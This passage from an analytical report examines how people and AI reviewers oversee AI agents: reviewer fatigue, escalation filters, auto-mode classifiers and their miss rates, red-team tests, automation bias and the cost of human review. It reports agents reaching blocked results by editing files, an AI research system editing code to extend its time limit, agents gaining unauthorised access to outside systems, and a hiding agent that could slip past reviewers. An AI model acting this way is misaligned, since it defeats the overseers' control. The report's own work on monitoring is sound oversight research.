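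Escalating every action is worse than the best filter setting in each case, because reviewing safe actions uses up attention that the reviewer needs for dangerous ones later. But escalating fewer actions helps only if the filter picks out dangerous actions better than chance. If it chose at random, escalating everything would catch the most, because even an exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of the dangerous actions they see.

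Turan presents this as a modelling result, since the fatigue is simulated and the decline follows from the assumed formula. The 125 actions are a small set, weighted towards hard cases, and Turan alone decided which were dangerous. Three AI personas that labelled the same actions agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe.

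The order of the actions also seems to matter. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the queue, the formula implies that about 51% of them would get through at full escalation with C = 25, rather than 57%.

Dangerous actions were also far more common than in real use, with 83 of the 125 actions labelled as needing approval or blocking. The case for filtering is stronger when danger is rarer. Working without a break, one person with C = 25 would catch on average 4.7 of the 10 dangerous actions by reviewing the 109 alerts from the earlier example, compared with about 2 by reviewing all 10,000 actions.

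Someone could also overload a reviewer to get a harmful action approved, so limiting what reaches the reviewer is partly a security measure.

### If a fresh reviewer misses more

The model's most generous assumption is that a fresh reviewer catches everything. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers only 12 approval decisions each, half of them about unsafe actions. In one scenario, the user had told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copied raw invoice rows into a file and asked to send it. The recipient was approved and the file name looked harmless, so only someone who knew how the agent had made the file could see the problem.

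Volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests when they saw an ordinary prompt, and 24% when the display stated the user's original restriction and the combined effect of the agent's steps. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation for the 55%, because the ordinary prompt often left out information the volunteers needed.

The next table shows how Turan's results for C = 25 change if the reviewer's hit rate is lower by the same factor throughout.

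| Fresh reviewer's hit rate | Let through at the best share | Let through if everything is escalated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (Turan's assumption) | 42% | 57% | 15 points |
| 76% (combined-effect display) | 56% | 67% | 11 points |
| 45% (ordinary prompt) | 74% | 81% | 7 points |
| 17% (Anthropic's testers, early in a session) | 90% | 93% | 3 points |

The best share of cases to escalate is still 64%, because multiplying every hit rate by the same number doesn't change which setting catches the most. But the benefit of finding that share shrinks to almost nothing. In this model, replacing the ordinary prompt with the better display prevents more misses than tuning the threshold.

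If a weak reviewer doesn't get worse with load, the optimum disappears and escalating every case catches the most. The decline among Anthropic's testers was roughly as steep in relative terms as Turan's fall from 100% to 20%, which gives some support to the version in the table.

Better reviews also take longer. The median decision took 33 seconds with the combined-effect display and 16 with the ordinary prompt, so a reviewer could make about 110 decisions an hour instead of 220. If one request in ten were dangerous and each display's hit rate stayed the same, the reviewer would catch about 8 dangerous requests an hour with the combined-effect display and 10 with the ordinary prompt. Slower review therefore makes the most sense when a filter has already cut the queue to a length the reviewer can finish.

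Hossain and colleagues also showed some volunteers the same facts in a chronological log. These volunteers approved 32.5% of unsafe requests and took slightly longer. The better display's advantage over the log may be due to chance, but people clearly did better with either than with the ordinary prompt.

### Learning to defer

Researchers studied how to divide cases between people and AI long before AI agents existed. The simplest method, which dates to work by C. K. Chow in 1970, gives a person any case on which the model is unsure. In 2018 David Madras and colleagues objected that this ignores how well the person would do. Their alternative, called learning to defer, trains the system on human errors as well as the model's own. If the model is 70% likely to be right, it should hand the case to a person who is 90% likely to be right, but keep it if the person is only 60% likely to be right.

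Without a capacity limit, this rule could send every case to the best expert. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) fixes this with a system called DeCCaF. One model estimates whether a case is fraudulent, and another estimates how likely each expert is to judge it correctly. DeCCaF learns from past decisions and needs only one expert's opinion per case. A solver then assigns a batch of cases, such as a day's, all at once to minimise the expected cost of errors without exceeding anyone's capacity.

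The test of DeCCaF used applications for bank accounts, 1.1% of which were fraudulent, and nine simulated analysts. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In one typical scenario, the cost per 100 cases was 3.4 units, compared with 3.6 for an earlier learning-to-defer method, 4.0 for assigning cases at random among the analysts and the classifier, and 4.6 for the classifier alone. Random assignment thus achieved about half of DeCCaF's improvement over the classifier. In another of the six scenarios, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment.

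Sending the hardest cases to the best analyst can also make that analyst look bad. Alves and colleagues suggest giving every analyst some random cases, so that an employer can compare analysts fairly and the system keeps learning about each one.

DeCCaF limits how many cases each person gets but assumes that their accuracy doesn't change with load. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption in a system called FALCON, which decides who should take each case based on the image and the number of cases it has already sent to a person. The simulated person's accuracy rises briefly at the start and then declines along an S-shaped curve. Training rewards FALCON for each correct decision and penalises it if the person's total workload leaves a set range. FALCON can therefore learn to reserve the periods when a person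 is most accurate for the cases that are hard for the AI.

The researchers tested FALCON on four sets of images, including photographs and tissue samples. It was 0.9 to 3 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier method, depending on the set, when averaged over every possible split of the work between the person and the AI. With people whose pattern of fatigue it hadn't trained on, its advantage was about 4 points when they tired quickly and 2.5 when they barely tired.

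All these people were simulated too. One test used a fatigue curve from real radiologists, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, but those radiologists didn't judge any of FALCON's images. That decline is much steeper than the English breast screening trial would suggest. FALCON treats every case as equally tiring and allows no recovery within a session, so it can't be used to decide when a reviewer should take a break.

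Either system would be harder to apply to agents than to image sorting, because it requires data on which past decisions were right, and approval records rarely include this. Planted cases could supply some of that data.

### Asking for less attention

An organisation can also reduce the number of decisions that need a person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that approval of single actions is already showing strain, and lists alternatives such as reviewing plans and flagging irreversible actions. The table compares several review rules for 10,000 actions, each of which would otherwise trigger a prompt. It assumes that reviewing an action takes one minute, reviewing a plan takes three, and each plan covers 40 actions, about the number in a typical Claude Code session.

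| Rule | Requests | Review time |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 10,000 | 167 hours |
| Approve actions in batches of ten | 1,000 | 167 hours |
| Limit permissions with a sandbox | 1,600 | 27 hours |
| Approve plans instead of steps | 250 | 12.5 hours |
| Ask only about irreversible actions | 80 | 1.3 hours |

**Plans.** A person can judge a plan, and users of Claude Code reject far more plans than single actions. But approval covers only what the agent intended at the start. In the invoice scenario, the agent could have presented a good plan, because it copied the raw rows only after reading a vendor's note midway through the task. Approving plans is therefore safe only if something else detects when the agent departs from them.

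**Irreversible actions.** Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of about a million tool calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If people reviewed only these actions, the company with 100 agents and 6,000 actions an hour would face 48 requests an hour at that rate. One reviewer could handle them, compared with the 133 needed to review every action. Claude classified each call from that call alone, so the 0.8% may leave out some irreversible actions. Reviewing only these actions also relies on somebody noticing reversible damage in time to undo it. Anthropic applies similar reasoning in auto mode, which lets agents edit files inside a project without a check because version control keeps the old versions.

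Reviewing cases in batches lets a person switch tasks less often, but it saves little reading, and people can easily overlook an error in a long list of steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who checked a detailed record of an agent's actions missed small errors with large consequences. Cases in a batch also have to wait for review, so batching suits finished work better than questions an agent needs answered before it can continue.

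When several agents have questions for one person, the order of the answers matters. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled agents that share one person and can either ask a question or search existing records for the answer. They proved that no method that ranks each agent's question separately is always optimal, because the cost of answering one question depends on which others are waiting. They also found that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, since it can keep working while it waits. In simulations with three or four tasks, coordinating the questions cut total costs by 18–31% compared with three common rules. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly.

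Agents can also ask fewer questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) limited customer service agents to between one and three optional questions per task. This cut a measure of the attention they demanded by 36–73%, while the agents kept 86–94% of their score on the tasks. The measure gives more weight to questions that are hard to read or that the agent could have answered itself. The customers were simulated, and mandatory confirmations didn't count towards the limit. That exemption is sensible, because skipping a question about deleting an account does much more harm than skipping one about shoe size.

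A sandbox restricts which files and network addresses an agent can reach, so many actions inside it no longer need approval. Anthropic introduced two sandboxing features for Claude Code in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). According to Develeap's *Claude Code Sandboxing*, they reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal testing. A sandbox works even when the overseer is tired, but somebody has to configure it for each new capability, and an agent can still do damage within its limits. Anthropic has put most of its engineering effort into this kind of containment, and reports that many of its most surprising security failures involved containment.

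Rules that users write themselves are less reliable. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which exceeded what the user had asked for. Some participants approved every action. Others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

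The standing rules cut prompts from 18 to 10.9 per person, but the share of overreach blocked was 20 percentage points lower among people who used them. The rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was running. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, participants approved 133 when asked, and their "allow" rules let through the other 15.

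## What AI reviewers catch and how much human time they save

An AI reviewer, a model that checks another model's actions or outputs, can answer approval prompts that would otherwise go to a person. The time this saves depends on how much the person still has to read. The AI may decide most cases and hand back only those it can't settle, filter the cases so that a person reviews only the riskier ones, or advise a person who still checks everything. The table applies each arrangement to 10,000 actions that take a minute each to review, using invented figures for how well each one works.

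| Arrangement | Assumption | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI reviewer | A person reviews every action | 167 hours |
| AI advises | Each review takes 20% less time | 133 hours |
| AI filters | A person reviews the riskiest 10% | 17 hours |
| AI decides alone | It hands back ten actions | 10 minutes |

An AI reviewer that only advises a person saves the least human time, because the person still looks at every case. It can also add time, because the person has to read the advice too. An AI reviewer that decides alone saves nearly all of the person's time, but then no one catches what it misses.

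### How auto mode screens actions

Claude Code's auto mode makes decisions without asking the user. By 12 November 2026, it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Auto mode lets an agent read files, search text and edit files inside the project without a check. A classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer. Users' own narrow permission rules still apply, but auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to let any program run, such as the Python rules many users have written. The classifier's fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about it and makes the final decision.

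The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. Anthropic removed these so that neither the agent's arguments nor text from a malicious web page could lead the classifier to approve an action. As a result, if an agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. A separate probe scans the tools' results for hidden instructions and warns the agent about them.

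When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

### What auto mode misses

Auto mode's false alarm rate of 0.4% comes from 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff. Its 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, it missed 5.7%.

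In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" hasn't given permission to overwrite the project's history. An attentive user has an advantage in these cases because they already know what they meant, which the classifier has to infer.

Miss rates also depend heavily on the kind of work. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 prompts that made the user's goal clear but left the target or the acceptable risk vague. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. Part of the reason is that its classifier never examines edits inside the project, which made up 37% of all the actions that changed something. When the usual command wasn't available, agents often got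 the same result by editing a file. Among the 160 actions the classifier did examine, it still missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the authorised ones.

Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous tasks, so their 81% miss rate isn't an estimate for ordinary use. They also ran the test in April 2026, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier. But a company whose staff give agents vague instructions about shared servers can't assume its own miss rate is close to 17%.

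An action can be unsafe even when the user clearly asked for it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool. Auto mode allowed the requested command, but the tool also overwrote the project's source code. In another case, a database command dropped three tables as a side effect. The paper instead proposes running the command in a sandbox and giving the AI reviewer a short report of what changed. The median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw record, and the median approval still took about three seconds. Reports this short could also help human reviewers.

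Attackers look for such gaps. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened auto mode's classifier, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Of those unseen attacks, auto mode now caught about half of the ones it had missed before the update, and missed about 2% of the ones it had caught. For seen and unseen attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

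The gain on unseen attacks is good evidence that Anthropic didn't just patch the examples it had received. But the announcement doesn't give the false alarm rate after the change, so part of the gain may come from the classifier being stricter about everything. Anthropic also warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real work, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

Another test shows why it matters what auto mode is compared with. The testing company Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection attacks ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. With permission checks switched off, the average success rate was still only 0.09%, or less than one attempt in 720. The models themselves resisted nearly all of the attacks, leaving almost nothing for the AI reviewer to catch.

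### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in everyday use, examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. All came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant harm at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

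This is the only one of Anthropic's comparisons that concerns harm in real work, and its result agrees with that of the experiment with 1,053 testers. But Anthropic ran it on its own product, and users chose their own mode. Many switch to manual approval when the stakes are high. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he checks every action himself when a session touches live infrastructure, which Anthropic recommends. Manual sessions may therefore contain more serious harm because they contain more dangerous work. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity, including minor harm, which makes it less likely that the more dangerous work explains the whole gap.

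Using only flagged sessions causes another problem. Suppose people run 10,000 sessions in each mode and 24 in each cause serious harm, so the modes are equally safe. If the pipeline flags 380 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions is 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode, so auto mode would look safer. Auto mode sessions may well attract more flags, because the agent works for longer without stopping. Longer sessions also give an agent more chances to do harm, which would make auto mode look worse. Anthropic could remove both problems by giving randomly chosen accounts a different default mode and counting harm across all their sessions.

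### Time saved when the AI decides

The time involved is clearer for Auto-review, OpenAI's comparable system for Codex. Trębacz and colleagues present an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. A sandbox let 9,280 run without review. Auto-review checked the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, so only three actions reached a person.

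At a minute each, people would have needed 12 hours to review those 720 actions, but only three minutes to review the three. Someone who clicks through each prompt in five seconds spends only an hour on all 720, so Auto-review can save them at most an hour. For that person, the main benefits are better checking and fewer interruptions. Most of the reduction also came from the sandbox, which removed 93% of the actions before the AI reviewer checked any.

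In tests on synthetic cases, Auto-review caught 90.3% of actions that went further than the user wanted. Red-teamers still found ways to mislead it into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review doesn't protect against an agent that hides its intentions, because such an agent could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

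### Filtering mammograms

The best evidence that an AI filter can save expert time comes from breast cancer screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could make most second readings unnecessary. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned to standard double reading or AI-supported screening.

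The AI scored each mammogram in the second group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which were about 7% of the total. The AI also marked suspicious areas on mammograms with scores of 8 or more. The software hid these marks at first, and radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of their own reading.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
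|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Meetings to decide difficult cases | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women called back | 772 | 765 |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with almost no increase in false alarms. Readings couldn't have fallen by more than 50%, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

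The trial measured the number of readings but not the time they took. Radiologists may have spent longer on each reading because they had AI scores and marks to consider, and they held 65 more meetings, each with two radiologists. But each reading would have had to take about 79% longer to cancel out the saving, which seems unlikely because most mammograms had no marks.

Some of the extra cancers that screening finds might never have caused harm, so a stronger test is how many cancers it missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference could easily be chance, but the trial ruled out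 an increase of more than 20%, which was its aim. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, and the false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

The radiologists sometimes overruled the AI. They had instructions to call back women in the top 1% of risk scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 39% of them. Hernström and colleagues showed them each woman's risk score from the start, so that they would miss fewer cancers among high-risk mammograms and raise fewer false alarms among low-risk ones. This turns the prevalence effect into an advantage. Because the trial combined filtering, risk scores and marks, it can't show how much each contributed to the extra cancers found.

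Other screening programmes may not see the same results. Science Media Centre España's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* points out that the trial took place in one country with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites some support from elsewhere, a non-randomised study in which detection rose by 17% and reading work fell by 34%.

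MASAI also doesn't show that an AI can safely clear cases alone. Its AI replaced the second of two human readers, whereas auto mode replaces the only human reviewer. The equivalent for agents would be a company that had two people check every change, then used an AI to limit the second person's checks to the riskiest 7%.

### Advice and review time

The evidence is mixed on whether AI advice saves time for someone who still checks everything. *DeputyDev* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 200 engineers, some of whom had an AI assistant review pull requests for them. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) reports that the assistant cut average review time by 23% per pull request and by 40% per line of code. For the two figures to differ this much, either the pull requests with AI help were longer or the savings came mostly on short ones. If the pull requests differed between the groups,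 some of the time saved may not be due to the assistant.

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial at Meta in which an AI suggested code changes in response to reviewers' comments. Reviewers who could see the suggestions spent 5.5% longer looking at the code, because they felt they had to check the AI's changes as well. When Meta showed the suggestions only to the code's author and collapsed them for reviewers, the increase disappeared.

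These results are compatible because an AI comment that points to a bug can save the reviewer a search, while an AI patch gives the reviewer more code to judge. False alarms can also use up the time that good comments save. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) finds that models often reject correct code, and that more detailed instructions can make this worse. The models' explanations can be persuasive even when they don't support the verdict, so a reviewer may need time to establish that the code is correct.

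OpenAI designed its AI code reviewer to show a finding only if the expected benefit exceeds the time a person needs to verify it plus the damage from a possible false alarm. If a correct finding saves an hour and takes ten minutes to check, it is worth showing when it has more than a one in six chance of being right. The threshold is somewhat higher if false alarms also make developers stop reading. OpenAI chose to catch slightly fewer real problems in order to raise fewer false alarms. This is reasonable as long as human reviewers keep looking for the problems the AI leaves out.

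### Advice and accuracy

Several experiments suggest that reviewers don't keep looking for defects after reading an AI's review. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) had 29 professional developers review programs with planted defects. Some started from scratch and others from a review written by ChatGPT. Either way, they found a median of 50% of the defects, and the time they took did not differ significantly.

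ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted defects on average, and the developers who started from them added very little. They kept most of ChatGPT's comments and mainly looked at the lines it mentioned. In total, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for developers who started from scratch. In a third version of the experiment, developers received a review that listed every planted defect, and they usually reported all of them.

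Today's models are much better than the one in that experiment, and critiques from OpenAI's CriticGPT were already helping people find bugs in 2024. Better critiques should improve the results, because people mostly keep the critiques they receive. But AI reviewers still miss many errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) combined the findings of AI reviewers from different model families, and these matched only 56.7% of the planted errors. An automatic matcher decided which errors counted as found, so the true figure may differ somewhat.

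Short summaries may be easier to check than a full critique. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested this with 86 programmers, using assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true when a function finishes. Programmers could in principle read a few assertions instead of the whole program, if they can tell when an assertion is wrong.

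Participants judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. As reviewers, they would wrongly flag 26% of the correct assertions. If 5% of assertions were wrong, fewer than one in ten of their flags would point to a real error.

AI-written explanations in plain English didn't improve participants' accuracy overall. Explanations that didn't match the assertion led to worse judgements than accurate ones did, and participants were more confident with them (4.25 out of 5) than with no explanation (3.99). The assertions came from older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models would make fewer mistakes, but the experiment tested people's ability to recognise mistakes, which wouldn't necessarily improve.

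### When a person and an AI do worse together

Automation bias can cancel out the benefit of having two reviewers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, far more often than those of a real screening system, so the size of the effect may differ in practice.

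An AI can also mislead people by missing a problem, because they look less carefully where it has found nothing. In another study that Sánchez describes, ten British screening readers caught 71% of a set of cancers without AI help, but 39% with an AI that had failed to flag them. The study was small and included an unusually high number of AI errors, but its result resembles what the developers did with ChatGPT's reviews.

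The accuracy of a person who receives AI advice is

accuracy of the pair = a × g + (1 − a) × w

where a is the AI's accuracy, g is how often the person ends up right when the AI is right, and w is how often the person ends up right when the AI is wrong. The table assumes that the person is right 80% of the time alone and 95% of the time when the AI is right. Without automation bias, wrong advice has no effect on them, so w is 80%. With it, w is 25%, about the figure for moderately experienced radiologists in the experiment with false suggestions.

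| AI alone | Person alone | Pair without automation bias | Pair with automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 89% | 67% |
| 80% | 80% | 92% | 81% |
| 90% | 80% | 94% | 88% |
| 99% | 80% | 95% | 94% |

A weak AI lowers the person's accuracy, because they accept many of its mistakes. With a 90% accurate AI, the person gains 2.5 percentage points by correcting its errors but loses 4.5 by rejecting correct advice, so the AI would do better alone. With a 99% accurate AI, even someone who corrected every error would have to reject less than about 1% of the correct advice to improve on the AI alone.

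A person and an AI reviewer work best together when they are about equally good and the person can tell when the AI is wrong. But when missing a dangerous action does far more harm than blocking a safe one, a person who wrongly stops some safe actions may still be worth having for the few dangerous ones they catch.

Sánchez discusses a trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed difficult cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those who couldn't scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't measure why the doctors gained so little from using the model. They may have rejected correct suggestions, or they may have asked it poor questions.

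Training doesn't reliably prevent automation bias. In a further trial, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but wrong suggestions still made their reasoning less accurate. The course may have reduced the effect, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

Advice that is easy to check seems to work better. During colonoscopies, software that highlighted possible growths on the screen raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a growth from 40% to 55%. A doctor can inspect a highlighted spot in a moment, whereas checking a diagnosis requires most of the reasoning needed to reach it. Sánchez suggests that this explains the different results, though no trial has tested it directly. An overseer of agents could check "this line sends the file to an outside server" more easily than "this change is safe".

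Another remedy is to show the advice only after the person has made their own judgment, as MASAI did with its marks. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* recommends the same for code. But a reviewer who must review the code first saves no reading time. Developers may also dislike this order. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar generally preferred to receive the AI's review at the start rather than ask for it, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

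### Conditions behind the measured savings

MASAI could show that its time savings were safe because the researchers eventually learned which women had cancer. Screening and follow-up found about 420 cancers in the AI group, enough to estimate the share that screening caught to within about 4 percentage points. Auto mode's 17% miss rate is less certain because it is based on 52 cases. If one agent action in 1,000 is dangerous, a company would have to review about 420,000 actions to find 420 dangerous ones, which would take 7,000 hours at a minute each. Some missed dangers become obvious later, like a deleted database, but the company may never discover a leaked password.

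The cases in MASAI were also stable. MASAI used one version of the AI and one type of machine throughout, and tumours don't change their appearance to get past software. By contrast, agents' work changes whenever a company adopts a new model or gives agents a new tool, and attackers adapt on purpose. Auto mode's miss rates of 17% and 81% show how much can depend on the cases.

An AI's error rates have to be measured in the setting where people will rely on it. Sánchez describes a commercial model that hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers checked it against more than 38,000 hospital stays, they found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw alerts for one patient at a time, so they could not see these error rates themselves.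 By contrast, a system that screens for eye disease in people with diabetes went through a trial with 900 patients before anyone relied on it without a specialist. It caught 87% of cases and wrongly flagged 9% of patients without the disease, so clinics knew roughly what error rates to expect.

A company could create similar conditions for narrow, repetitive agent work, such as routine software updates. It could run the AI reviewer alongside its human reviewers for a few weeks and give both the same planted dangerous cases. With 400 planted cases, it could measure a miss rate of 17% to within about 4 percentage points before letting the AI decide any real cases alone.

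## Where the human work goes when AI does the checking

A company that tests its AI reviewer on 400 planted cases needs somebody to write them, and that time belongs in any estimate of what the reviewer saves. People still have to decide the cases the AI escalates, audit some of those it lets through, and do the upkeep, meaning the rules, tests and repairs that keep it working. For a day with N actions,

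human time = N × e × tₑ + N × (1 − e) × a × tₐ + U

where e is the share of actions the AI escalates, a the share of the rest that people audit, tₑ and tₐ the time each case takes, and U the upkeep. The table uses invented figures for 10,000 actions a day.

| Work | Cases a day | Time per case | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check every action | 10,000 | 20 seconds | 55.6 |
| With an AI reviewer: escalated cases (2%) | 200 | 3 minutes | 10.0 |
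| With an AI reviewer: audits (1% of the rest) | 98 | 5 minutes | 8.2 |
| With an AI reviewer: upkeep | | | 4.0 |
| With an AI reviewer: total | | | 22.2 |

Human review time falls by 60%. If each person can review for six hours a day, the company needs four people instead of ten. But those four have a harder job, because the AI has taken the easy cases. Their average case takes 3.7 minutes, up from 20 seconds.

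### What would erase the saving

Each row of the next table changes one figure to the value that brings human time back to 55.6 hours. In the last row, the change instead reduces the time needed without AI to 22.2 hours.

| Input | Starting value | Value at which the saving disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions escalated | 2% | 8.8% |
| Time per escalated case | 3 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Share of passed actions audited | 1% | 5.1% |
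| Time per audit | 5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Upkeep per day | 4 hours | 37 hours |
| Actions per day | 10,000 | 28,400 |
| Time per action when people check everything | 20 seconds | 8 seconds |

False alarms can quickly offset the human work that AI checking saves. The fast first stage of Claude Code's auto mode flags 8.5% of safe actions, and a company that sent all of those to people for review would save them almost no work.

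The saving also depends on how carefully people worked before. Someone who clicked through each prompt in five seconds spent only 14 hours on 10,000 actions. For that person, the new arrangement takes eight hours more, so it is worthwhile only if the checking is better.

The saving is most likely to be lost through growth in the number of actions. Neely (2026) reports in *When agents scale, human-sized systems break first* (Anthropic) that Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. If the actions in the example also grew twelvefold, checking them all by hand would take 667 hours a day. The AI would still save two thirds of that work, but people would spend 222 hours a day on the rest, four times as much as before the AI reviewer arrived.

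The AI reviewer may make some of that growth possible. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. A company that removes this constraint will probably run more agents.

### Rules, hard cases and alerts

Instead of answering thousands of small questions, an overseer has to set a few general rules in advance, such as which servers an agent may change. A mistake in a rule can do more damage than one mistaken approval, because a rule that wrongly permits deletions can cause damage every day until somebody notices. Writing rules also takes time, and in Yan's experiment the rules didn't reliably save time overall.

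A rule also has to be kept where the agent can't change it. Passi and Singh describe The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. When its experiments ran over the time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Somebody then had to find out why the limit hadn't held.

The cases that reach a person often depend on what the user wanted. The user who started the agent knows the answer but has to interrupt other work to give it, while a central team has not seen the earlier steps. At 250 words a minute, a team member can read 750 words in three minutes, about a tenth of the log that five agents produced for the trivia question about presidents' birthplaces. The team will usually rely on a summary instead, and if the AI reviewer writes it, the summary may leave out whatever the reviewer overlooked.

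Passi and Singh list four requirements for oversight: knowledge of what the system can and can't do, observation of what it is doing, control over it, and intervention in time. A central team that receives only a command and two buttons has a way to intervene, but it knows little about what the system can do and sees little of what it is doing.

A real alert takes much longer than three minutes. In 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI agents gained unauthorised access to systems run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) objects to describing this as agents "going rogue", because the phrase hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. An investigation that addresses Singh's objection has to establish why the agents had so much freedom and what the company must change. If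 that takes one person a week, it uses more than all the time saved in a day in the worked example.

AI can do much of the searching when an investigation covers more transcripts than people could read. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) describes a search for cybersecurity evaluations in which Anthropic's models had reached the open internet. Anthropic found four such evaluations, all built by the same outside partner. At a minute per transcript, people would have needed eight million hours, or about 4,000 working years, to read all 481 million. If each of the four evaluations had left a single transcript, even a random sample of one million would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them.

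### Keeping the AI reviewer reliable

An AI reviewer that has stopped working can look the same as one that has found nothing wrong, because neither raises an alarm. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that Anthropic's filters for dangerous biological content were off for 11 months, during which 133 million exchanges took place, in the system that collects feedback from contractors. One setting had switched off both the blocking and the logs that would have shown that something was missing.

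Anthropic later had a model scan the conversations it had kept, and people read 62 that the model had flagged as high-risk. They found no misuse that had given an attacker practical help. That is a small amount of human work for 133 million exchanges, but the finding depends on the model having flagged the right conversations. A simple daily test, sending the filter a message it should always block, could have revealed much sooner that the filter was off.

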